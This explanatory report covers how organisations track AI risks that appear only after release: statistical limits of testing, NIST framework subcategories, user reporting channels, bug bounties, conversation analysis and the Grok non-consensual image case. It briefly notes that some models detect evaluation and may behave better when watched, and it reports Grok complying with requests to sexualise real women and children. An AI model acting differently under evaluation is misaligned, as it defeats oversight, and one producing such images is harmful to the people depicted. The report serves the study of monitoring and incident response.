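# User Feedback, Repeated Red Teaming and Review Intervals for AI Risks That Appear After Release

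## Which AI risks appear only after release, and how are they tracked?

Organisations usually test AI systems before releasing them. Staff or outside evaluators run sets of prompts, count how often the system fails and try to provoke harmful behaviour. These tests miss some risks. An *emergent risk* is one that nobody identified before release and that appears in use, or one that arises later because the system, its users or its surroundings change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists invented facts, flattery of the user, security exploits and false claims among the problems people have reported in systems already in use.

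Several parties encounter these risks, but each has only partial information about them. The *developer* builds the model, and the *deployer* puts it to use in a product or service. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, whereas a hospital that builds an assistant on another company's model is only a deployer. An *end user* interacts with the system directly. An *affected community* consists of people the system affects whether or not they use it, such as job applicants whose CVs it ranks. A developer often does not know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use and shares what it learns, and the deployer knows little about how the model works internally.

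### Failures too rare for a test to show

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of conversations, and testers run n independent tests. The chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could still be after a clean run, one looks for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

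A system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure can still have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 10,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | up to 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | up to 1,000 |
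| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | up to 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be zero. But the table also shows why more testing is a poor solution. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three full days of the service's traffic. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 97% chance of going undetected in 3,000 tests, and would then occur about 100 times a day after release.

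A small deployer with 2,000 conversations a day would see the same fault only about once every 50 days, and might well take it for a fluke. Small deployers therefore depend heavily on hearing about faults from the developer or one another.

Tests are not a random sample of real use, although all of the above assumes they are. Testers write prompts for the failures they already have in mind. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments before release as tests against anticipated failures in controlled settings. Suppose 1% of real conversations are of a kind that the test set omits, and the system fails in a fifth of them. The overall failure rate is then 0.2%, twice the bound from 3,000 clean tests, and the service produces 20,000 failures a day. Adding more prompts of the kinds already tested would never reveal these failures.

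The other assumptions are shaky as well:

- **Independence.** If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 scenarios, they may carry little more information than 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%.
- **Recognition.** A test counts as clean when nobody notices a failure. If the graders catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles. Rao and colleagues found practitioners short of reliable reference answers to grade against.
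- **Same behaviour in test and use.** A model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so one clean pass does not clear a prompt. Some models also detect that they are under evaluation. If they behave better when they do, the tests measure a different p from the one that users meet.

Testing can also overestimate how often a fault occurs in use, because adversarial prompts are harsher than ordinary conversation. For faults that testers anticipated, the actual rate may be far below the bound. This gives some reassurance about known risks but very little about those that emerge after release.

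### Uses that nobody foresaw

A larger sample does not help if the testers have the wrong idea of what people will do with the system, which is hard to predict for general-purpose models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that what such a model can do depends on the context, the prompting, the tools attached to it and the other software that uses its output. A developer can't test every combination that its customers will assemble. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating misuse immature and find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

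Risks can appear after release through misuse, but also when well-meaning people use a system outside the setting its makers had in mind. The same answer can be harmless for one reader and dangerous for another. A participant in one of the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report used children, elder care and doctors to illustrate how the stakes depend on who is using the system. Deployers often do not know who that is, partly because collecting the information would intrude on privacy. Employers can also miss some AI use at work, since staff with an approved tool may still put work questions to a different one through a personal account.

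### Changes after the test

An accurate test result can be wrong six months later. The obvious cause is a new version of the model, as with the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Less obviously, a deployer may connect the model to a new tool or database, or a supplier may add features to a product that the deployer has already approved. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists data that change over time, sometimes sharply and without warning, as one of the differences between AI and traditional software.

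Users also change as they learn what the system is good at, come to trust it and stop checking its answers. An error rate that was tolerable in the first month therefore does more damage in the twelfth. Rerunning the original tests would not reveal this, because the code has not changed.

### How a finding travels

Organisations rely on three practices to catch problems that pre-release tests missed. A *reporting channel* is any way for people to tell the organisation about a problem, such as a button, a form, an email address or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for faults they find. *Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. One complete exercise, from choosing scenarios to retesting the fixes, is a *round*. A *risk register* is a maintained list of risks, with each one's score, owner, safeguards and next review date.

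An invented example shows how user feedback, red teaming and reviews connect. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on another company's model. A mother reports through the feedback button that the chatbot gave twice the right dose for her child, because she typed the weight in pounds and the chatbot read it as kilograms. She noticed the error, so nobody was harmed. Staff reproduce it and pass it to the red team, which tries stones, mixed units and other languages and finds that the fault is wider than the report suggested. The risk goes into the register with the head of the online service as its owner. Engineers make the chatbot confirm the unit, and the red team retests it. The prompts that exposed the fault join the *regression suite*, a stored set of tests that the organisation reruns to check whether known faults have returned. A new model version from the developer is a *trigger*, an event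 that starts a review before the scheduled date. If no trigger occurs, the review happens when the *maximum interval* runs out.

The mother's report described a *near miss*, an event in which an AI system could have contributed to harm but did not. If the child had taken the dose and fallen ill, it would have been an *incident*. Sidhu and colleagues show that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts near harm as an incident, while the definitions in the EU AI Act and from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, cover only harm that has happened. An organisation that copies a legal definition into its reporting form will tend to lose the near misses, which warn of a risk without anyone having been harmed. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses through systems like those in aviation, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent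 for AI.

Automated monitoring is faster than the button and covers far more conversations, but in an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure covers only detected incidents, and it comes from cloud services, where faults often leave a trace in the logs. Bad advice that a user follows at home leaves no such trace, so monitors probably catch a smaller share of harms of that kind. Both methods are meant to shorten the *detection delay*, the time between the start of a problem and its discovery by the organisation. In product-safety law, gathering information about a product after release is called *post-market monitoring*.

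### The NIST framework

Much of this vocabulary comes from NIST, the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions: GOVERN (policies and responsibilities), MAP (the system's context and possible effects), MEASURE (testing and tracking) and MANAGE (acting on the results). These functions contain 72 subcategories, each briefly describing something an organisation should have in place. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists them all, and three groups of them deal directly with emergent risk.

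MEASURE 3 covers tracking risks over time. Under 3.1, an organisation has methods, staff and documentation for regularly identifying existing, unanticipated and emergent risks, based on both the intended and actual performance of the system in use. Subcategory 3.2 deals with risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. Emotional dependence on a chatbot might be one such risk, and an organisation can still collect cases and watch whether they multiply without an agreed metric. Subcategory 3.3 is the basis for reporting channels. It calls for processes through which end users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and for the results to be built into the organisation's evaluation metrics. A feedback button alone is not an appeal process, because it cannot change a decision about the person who appeals. Answering and closing complaints without changing any test also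 falls short, because the results never reach the evaluation metrics.

MEASURE 4 covers whether the measurements themselves are any good. Organisations should tie their methods to the setting in which the system operates and consult domain experts and end users about them (4.1). They should also have experts check whether the results show the system working consistently as intended (4.2), and record improvements or declines seen in field data and in consultation with affected communities (4.3). In the pharmacy case, this review would include asking why the original dosing tests used only kilograms.

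MANAGE 4 covers the response. Subcategory 4.1 calls for a working plan to monitor the system after release. The plan includes ways to collect and evaluate user input, appeal or override the system's outputs, respond to incidents, manage changes and retire the system. Subcategory 4.2 calls for organisations to build measurable improvements into system updates and stay in regular contact with interested parties. Subcategory 4.3 calls for them to tell the people concerned, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and to follow a set process for tracking and recovering from them.

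The framework is voluntary, and organisations may pick the subcategories that suit them. It uses words like "regularly" and "periodic" but sets no intervals. GOVERN 1.5 leaves each organisation to decide how often to review, so a company can follow the framework whether it reviews its risks every week or every three years. The accompanying playbook suggests actions but sets no intervals either. NIST's *Measure*, its chapter on testing and tracking, lists the appropriate interval for checking a system as a question for the organisation to answer in its own documentation.

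### What NIST has published since

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House ordered it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the US administration is trying to substitute for "artificial intelligence". According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft remains voluntary, keeps the four functions and the 72 subcategories, and pays more attention to generative systems and to agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It is compatible with version 1.0, so organisations using that version should not have to change much. Comments are open until 8 February 2027, and the wording may still change.

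NIST has also begun to work on incidents and monitoring as subjects of their own. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants. Its list of future work includes collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and working out the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

The March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues covers monitoring in more detail. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, so their findings describe what practitioners and researchers find difficult but don't measure which methods work. They conclude that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage. Their open questions include how often to monitor and whether the calendar or events should determine this. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The figures that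 exist come from other sources, mainly laws with reporting deadlines and companies' own policies.

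## How do organisations collect reports from users?

Large organisations usually collect reports through several channels, which different people use to report different problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the ways the company may learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, its own employees, support tickets, external reporting forms, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform.

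### Ratings, report buttons and support tickets

The simplest channel is a rating, usually a thumbs up or thumbs down under each answer. It takes one click, so an organisation can expect far more ratings than written reports. Each rating is tied to a particular answer, so staff can compare approval across model versions, languages or topics. But they can't tell from a thumbs down what was wrong, and users who miss an error may well approve of the answer. The mother in the pharmacy example noticed the wrong dose, but another parent might have missed it and given the same answer a thumbs up for being quick and clear. Product teams mostly look at totals rather than individual ratings. Some developers also train models on the ratings, which can cause faults.

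A report button typically asks for a category and a description. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI problems, including OpenAI's form for reporting content. Ordinary users can use that form to report content that breaks the company's policies or falls short of expectations. It has 12 to 15 fields, six to nine of them required. That is reasonable for someone who has seen something shocking, but few people will do it for an answer that was slightly off. The staff who enforce content rules usually read these reports, and they may not be the right people to judge whether a medical dose is correct.

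Customers file support tickets when they want something fixed. The tickets record failures that wasted somebody's time or money, such as when a deployer's product stopped working after a model update. Each ticket includes an account and a contact address, so staff can ask follow-up questions. However, a support agent's job is to solve the customer's problem. If a refund or a workaround does that, the agent closes the ticket, and the people who maintain the model may never hear about the fault. A simple remedy is to let any agent tag any ticket as a possible safety problem.

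### Incident forms

People use incident forms to report what harm occurred and whom it affected. Some organisations have their own forms. Other forms, such as those of the AI Incident Database and MITRE, a US non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems, are open to reports about any company's system. Journalists, researchers and members of the public can use the AI Incident Database's form.

Reporting forms vary widely in length. MITRE's form has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, while OpenAI's bug bounty form has seven. Editors and coordinators read the reports sent to outside bodies, and Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. A person who fills in a public database's form may therefore wrongly assume that the developer knows about the problem.

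### Bug bounties and disclosure programmes

A disclosure programme sets rules for testing by outside researchers but, unlike a bug bounty, does not pay them for reports. Both attract technically skilled people who deliberately look for faults, and their reports tend to be far more precise than an ordinary user's. A company's security team reads the reports, sometimes after a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne has checked them first.

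*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme and 8% offered only a contact address. The remaining 36% had no public channel for reports. The sample excludes companies that only put a chatbot on their website, so it provides little information about most deployers.

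Having a programme does not mean accepting every kind of AI fault. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI faults in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each type:

| Type of fault | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions in the model's input (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
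| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Talking the model out of its safety rules (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they show fairly clearly that companies pay for reports of faults that resemble ordinary security holes and often reject reports of the faults that most affect users. Google justifies excluding jailbreaks by arguing that each one affects only the user's own session and that preventing them completely may be infeasible. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. Some companies send excluded reports to another channel, but researchers have to know that it exists.

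Researchers may also fear legal trouble. A *safe harbour* is a promise of some legal protection for people who test in good faith. Of the policies that mention AI faults, 67% include one, compared with 18% of policies that do not mention AI. Ten companies run private bounties, open only to researchers they invite.

### Public forums and the press

Some people post about a problem online instead of reporting it to the company. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks first appear on social media. They blame this partly on confusing reporting channels, because developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Staff who monitor forums and the news can therefore find faults they would otherwise miss, including those raised by people who have given up on official channels.

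Social media posts are harder to use than user reports. A screenshot may leave out the earlier conversation or the model version, and it can be fake. Popular posts also tend to show funny or outrageous failures, which may not be common or serious. People are unlikely to post about a chatbot's advice on their debts or their health. Large companies can have communications or threat-intelligence staff monitor posts, but a small deployer may have nobody doing this.

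### Analysing conversations without reading them

All of these channels depend on somebody noticing a problem and choosing to mention it. Developers also hold the conversations themselves, but reading them would intrude on users' privacy, and there are far too many. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models without having staff read the raw text. It works in steps:

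1. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar topics lie close together, and sorts them into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
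5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Analysts see only the clusters, arranged from broad themes to narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit based on 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, analysing all 10 million daily conversations on the service described in the previous section would cost about $4,900 a day.

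Clio's main advantage is that analysts don't need to know what they are looking for. In one case it found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, spread across many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. Comparing Clio's clusters with the output of Anthropic's safety filters showed that the filters wrongly flagged innocent requests for help with CVs and missed many translations of sexually explicit text.

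Clio's privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic uses it for safety. In these runs, Anthropic skips the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Staff need to do this to act against abusive accounts, but it means the audit result does not apply to these runs.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) later used related methods to study conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data, and AI classifiers then labelled the conversations. The researchers analysed only the labels and simple measurements such as sentence length, and published only figures that combined more than 200 users. This is more cautious than Clio, but labels chosen in advance are less likely to reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Tamkin and colleagues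 could not give a formal mathematical guarantee of Clio's privacy and relied on tests. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information might be extracted from summaries of this kind.

Conversation analysis covers people who would never send a report, including those who did not notice that anything was wrong. However, it cannot show what people leave out of the conversation or do afterwards. Clio might have shown the pharmacy that many parents ask about doses, but not what a parent then gave the child or that a number typed as "40" meant pounds. It is also poor at finding rare events because it groups many similar conversations, whereas a single user report can be enough to expose a fault. Someone who sends a report has also chosen to share what happened and can answer questions about it.

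### Which channels do developers name?

In their July 2026 survey, Sidhu and colleagues checked the published safety frameworks of 11 developers for eight monitoring practices. They marked each practice as explicitly present, not mentioned, or vague, meaning that the developer made a general commitment without operational detail. Two of the eight concern reports from outside:

| Developer | Reporting channels | Bug bounties | Vague entries across all eight practices |
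|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Present | Present | 0 |
| Anthropic | Present | Present | 1 |
| Cohere | Not mentioned | Present | 2 |
| G42 | Present | Not mentioned | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Not mentioned | Present | 3 |
| Magic | Not mentioned | Present | 4 |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Vague | 3 |
| Microsoft | Present | Present | 2 |
| NVIDIA | Present | Present | 0 |
| OpenAI | Present | Present | 2 |
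| xAI | Not mentioned | Vague | 2 |

Of the 11 developers, six name a reporting channel and eight name a bug bounty, but nine are vague about at least one practice. Microsoft is among the more specific, requiring its product teams to have a repeatable process for collecting user feedback and dealing with problems after release.

The survey covers published policy, and companies may do more or less than they state. Meta's bounty entry is vague, yet Piao and colleagues list Meta among the nine companies that most actively support reports of AI faults. A developer that names a reporting channel may also leave the reports unread. The bounty column probably includes some unpaid programmes, because Sidhu and colleagues describe a programme for disclosing security faults at both Magic and NVIDIA but mention no payment.

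### How many problems do people catch?

As noted in the previous section, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents studied in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, in services such as the one through which customers use OpenAI's models. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7% of incidents.

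The 38.3% of incidents caught by people includes those caught by Microsoft's own engineers as well as by customers. The study does not separate the two groups, so the figure is not the share that users caught. Most of these incidents were not harmful answers. Among the severe cases that the researchers examined closely, 49.8% were slow or degraded service and 35.7% were failures to deploy a model or other resources. Only 14.5% involved bad output, meaning poor answers or faulty content filters, though the researchers note that users often reported this kind.

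The age of the products probably explains part of the gap between the two kinds of service. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other services. The share that people report may have fallen since, as monitoring improved.

Reports from people were less often false alarms than automatic alerts were (6.6% against 11.0%), but they more often went to the wrong team first, and the problems took longer to fix. An automatic alert identifies the failing service and often links to repair instructions, whereas a customer may know only that the answers have become strange.

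### What a usable report contains

A better form can narrow that gap. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, then designed a form that builds on their 2025 work on disclosing flaws in AI systems. They define a *flaw* as any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The form's core fields are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Optional fields help staff to reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is.

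For the pharmacy chatbot, the most useful parts of a report might look like this:

| Information | Why staff need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System, version and how the person reached it | The same model can behave differently in an app and on a website | Chatbot in the pharmacy's phone app, version attached automatically |
| Time and session identifier | Staff can find the conversation in the logs | Attached automatically, with the user's consent |
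| What happened and what should have happened | Staff may not recognise the answer as wrong | It gave the dose for a 40 kg child; it should have asked whether "40" meant pounds |
| Steps to reproduce | Engineers can check the fault and test a fix | Ask for a child's dose and enter the weight without a unit |
| Harm and people affected | Determines the urgency | No harm, because the mother noticed; other children at risk |
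| Whether the problem is already public | Others may copy or exploit it | No |

Many forms omit important details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user is, but most systems collect only the model's name. Only two of the 12 systems record whether the problem is already public.

Reporters want short forms, but the people who receive reports want detailed ones. As a compromise, Longpre and colleagues designed a form with six compulsory fields and up to 30 in all, which shows people only the questions relevant to their case. People can also answer "unknown", since users often cannot tell which model a product runs on. The deployer can fill in some of these details before passing the report to the developer. The design draws on expert advice and on trials in which security researchers reported real flaws,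 but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Sorting and answering reports

A few initial questions determine who should handle a report. On Longpre and colleagues' form, reporters state whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the normal process stops because even holding the evidence can be illegal, and the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

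Organisations then assess how severe the reported problem is. OpenAI first decides whether an event counts as a safety incident, then sets its severity and notifies the relevant teams. They investigate the cause, scope and impact, contain the problem, and check whether the law requires the company to report it. Google's bounty programme rates AI reports by impact and probability. Longpre and colleagues rate harm to individuals separately from harm to society, because flattery or subtle misinformation may seem minor in one conversation but become serious across millions.

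A scale based only on harm already done would put near misses such as the pharmacy report at the bottom, so staff should also ask what could plausibly have happened. A low rating can lead to a long delay. Chen and colleagues found that the least severe incidents took the longest to fix, because engineers often left them open. Emergent risks are especially likely to be neglected in this way, because the first report of one may describe only a small oddity.

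Duplicate reports are another problem. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood a reporting system, and suggested software that matches reports by meaning. Staff who merge duplicates should record how many there were, because the number of separate reports can be evidence of a wider fault.

People who report problems also expect an answer. Earlier research cited by Piao and colleagues found that slow replies, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback frustrate researchers who look for bugs. Of the policies that mention AI faults, 65% give a timetable for replying, compared with 31% of the others. Some companies commit to a fixed period such as 90 days, while others promise only to reply as soon as possible. A useful first reply confirms that a person has seen the report, and a later one explains what the organisation decided.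 Neither reply can reach someone who reported anonymously and left no contact details. Anonymous reporting is still useful because some people would otherwise stay silent for fear of retaliation, but only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow it.

### What a small deployer can do

A deployer with one chatbot and no security team can manage with much less. The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026) is two pages of guidance for the state's own AI systems. It assigns the work to the owner of each product, so a small company could follow it almost unchanged, even though Oregon is a large organisation.

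An organisation can ask users for a thumbs up or down after each answer, in the tool or at the foot of the page. Users who choose thumbs down then pick a category: wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other. They can add a description, a screenshot and an email address. The product owner or a delegate regularly reviews the feedback, rates problems by severity and uses them to guide corrections and updates. Before continuing to use the system, the owner should be able to promise that "a human will actually see it" when someone flags an error, and that repeated problems will lead to changes. In higher-risk uses, people must also be able to take a problem to a human for review and a response.

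This is a good minimum, but it has gaps. The form has no fields for the time or the system version, so a deployer should attach both automatically. "Regularly" could mean daily or quarterly. Ordinary uses carry no duty to reply. Oregon is still working on further requirements for higher-risk systems.

### Measuring whether a channel works

A lack of reports may mean that the system works well or that users can't find the reporting form. NIST's playbook suggests measuring how many people know about a feedback channel, how many take part, and how quickly the organisation responds and repairs faults. It also suggests tracking appeals and their results, but it sets no targets for any of these measures.

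Awareness matters because every step between a fault and a report loses people. Suppose that users notice 40% of the wrong answers a fault produces, that half of those users know about the channel, and that one in ten of those who know sends a report. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is general:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02

Only 2% of the wrong answers lead to a report. After 100 wrong answers, the organisation can expect two reports, but there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that it has received none. If every user knew about the channel, the chance of receiving none would fall below 2%. At the 2% reporting rate, the small deployer from the previous section, which meets a rare fault once every 50 days, would wait nearly seven years on average for its first report.

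A short survey can measure whether users know how to report problems. The results should be broken down by language and type of user, since a good average can hide a group that never reports. Even among the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted, many were unaware of the existing reporting options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Participation is better measured by reports per 1,000 conversations than by total reports, which rise and fall with traffic.

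Organisations should measure reply time up to the first reply from a person, because an automatic receipt doesn't show that anyone has read the report. Averages can also hide a few serious reports that waited for weeks, which is a reason to track the slowest replies at each level of severity. An organisation can test the whole route by sending in a realistic, clearly logged test report without warning the staff who handle reports, and timing how long it takes to reach someone who could fix the fault.

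## How can people affected by a system they do not use be heard?

Most of the channels described so far are built into a product and serve its users. Other people affected by a system may have no account and may not know that an AI was involved. Often they see only a result, such as a letter, a medical record or a picture. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that anyone a system affects should be able to report on it, including loan applicants, patients and relatives of chatbot users.

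A rejected loan applicant can't see her score, the software that produced it or how the bank treated similar people. She can't tell whether a faulty model or her own finances led to the refusal, so she has little to report except a suspicion. In a hypothetical case from Dai and colleagues, a non-profit collects such suspicions from all of one bank's applicants to find out whether a particular group fares worse. This requires the statistical tests described in the next section.

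When software transcribes a patient's visit and drafts the notes, the doctor is the user. Suppose the draft leaves out that a medicine must be taken every eight hours, and the doctor doesn't notice. The patient may not discover the error until the next appointment, if at all, and will probably blame the doctor. In a hospital project that Dai and colleagues describe, the people who report faults in such a tool are the health workers who use it.

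A person shown in a generated image may have even less contact with the system. Someone else supplied the photograph and wrote the request, and she may learn of the image from a stranger.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it in its own app or on X, a social network in the same corporate group, where the @Grok account answers requests in public threads. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had it digitally undress women and children in photographs. The fullest account of what the companies did is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report under Canada's privacy law.

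Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) describes what happened after Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a picture of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. During ten minutes on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more.

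The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total for roughly the same period at 1.8 million. The Canadian report takes no position on the number.

The table combines the Canadian chronology and the Reuters report with two announcements of investigations, one from Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, and one from the European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The last row comes from Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

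| Date | Event | Days after the companies began to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's | – |
| 28 December | X and xAI become aware of the images and start a crisis protocol | 0 |
| 2 January 2026 | Reuters reports complaints from French ministers and India's IT ministry | 5 |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation | 8 |
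| 8 January | xAI blocks such requests to @Grok and limits image generation there to paying users | 11 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 15 |
| 14 January | xAI extends the block to the rest of Grok | 17 |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner opens an investigation | 18 |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | 29 |
| 11 June | The Canadian commissioner publishes findings against both companies | 165 |
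| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case to illegal content, still without a finding | 290 |

The companies noticed the problem within five days of adding the button. The misuse may have begun earlier, because @Grok had been able to edit images since about April 2025. But most of the delay came after the companies knew. The Canadian commissioner called the wait of more than ten days for technical measures insufficient and untimely. A better reporting channel might have helped the companies notice the misuse sooner, but it would not have made them act faster once they knew.

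### Who complained, and how

In 2025, before the wave began, civil-society groups sent a letter warning that xAI was a small step away from a flood of non-consensual deepfakes. Three experts told Reuters that the company had ignored such warnings. If so, outsiders had identified the risk and only the company had missed its scale in its own assessments, so the risk was not emergent in the strict sense.

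After Yukari protested on X, copycats asked Grok for even more explicit pictures of her. According to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026), users also had Grok make manipulated images of Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, after she publicly criticised Musk and the chatbot. Complaining in public can bring further abuse, which is a strong reason to offer people a private way to complain.

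X let users report posts, and by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images on the basis of reports from Canada. If Canadians made or appeared in 1% of the 3 million images, or 30,000, the number of posts removed would be about 0.4% of that total. The comparison is rough, because X also removed posts that its own searches found, and many bikini pictures may not have met its definition of such material. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a comparable figure for the separate Grok app.

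Journalists who asked xAI about the images received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Governments seem to have had more success. The French ministers went to prosecutors and regulators, India's ministry wrote to X's local unit, and Ofcom set a deadline that fell one day after xAI's first technical measures. The timing is consistent with official pressure having sped up the response, but the companies were already working on the problem and might have acted that week anyway.

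In June Asato brought a claim for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, and in July she asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images of her. Such an order could bind xAI, which a user report can't do. But it would protect only her, and few people can bring such a case.

### What regulators achieved

The Canadian commissioner opened the case himself after press reports, without waiting for a depicted person to complain, so nobody had to prove that a particular picture existed. X and xAI argued that users were mainly responsible for what they generated. The commissioner disagreed, and found that the companies needed the express consent of the people shown and had no process for obtaining it.

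The report also explains how the companies overlooked these people. xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not of the @Grok account because, it said, the account processed no new kind of data. The commissioner replied that the risk was different because @Grok posts its pictures where anyone in the thread can see them. xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found a similar gap, as none of the three annual risk reports that X had produced under EU law assessed Grok.

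It is less clear whether the regulators stopped the images. X told the commissioner in March that violations had fallen by about half, but it was unclear what total had halved. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article does not say when the tests were done, so they may have come before some of the later safeguards.

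Regulators' limited powers explain some of this. The commissioner recommended suspending the image generator until the companies could show that its safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and regular monitoring. In its news release, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for the power to fine companies and issue orders. In the UK, Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, leaving only X under investigation. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026), an Ofcom director, suggested a new power to require interim action in urgent cases. As of early December, the European Commission's case had no outcome either, although a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools had just taken effect.

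### The 48-hour removal duty in the United States

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 lets people shown in an intimate image ask the platform that hosts it to remove it, whichever AI made it. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The FTC's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026) explains that covered platforms must let people report intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, and must remove them and any copies within 48 hours. If a platform fails to do so, the person can complain to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency.

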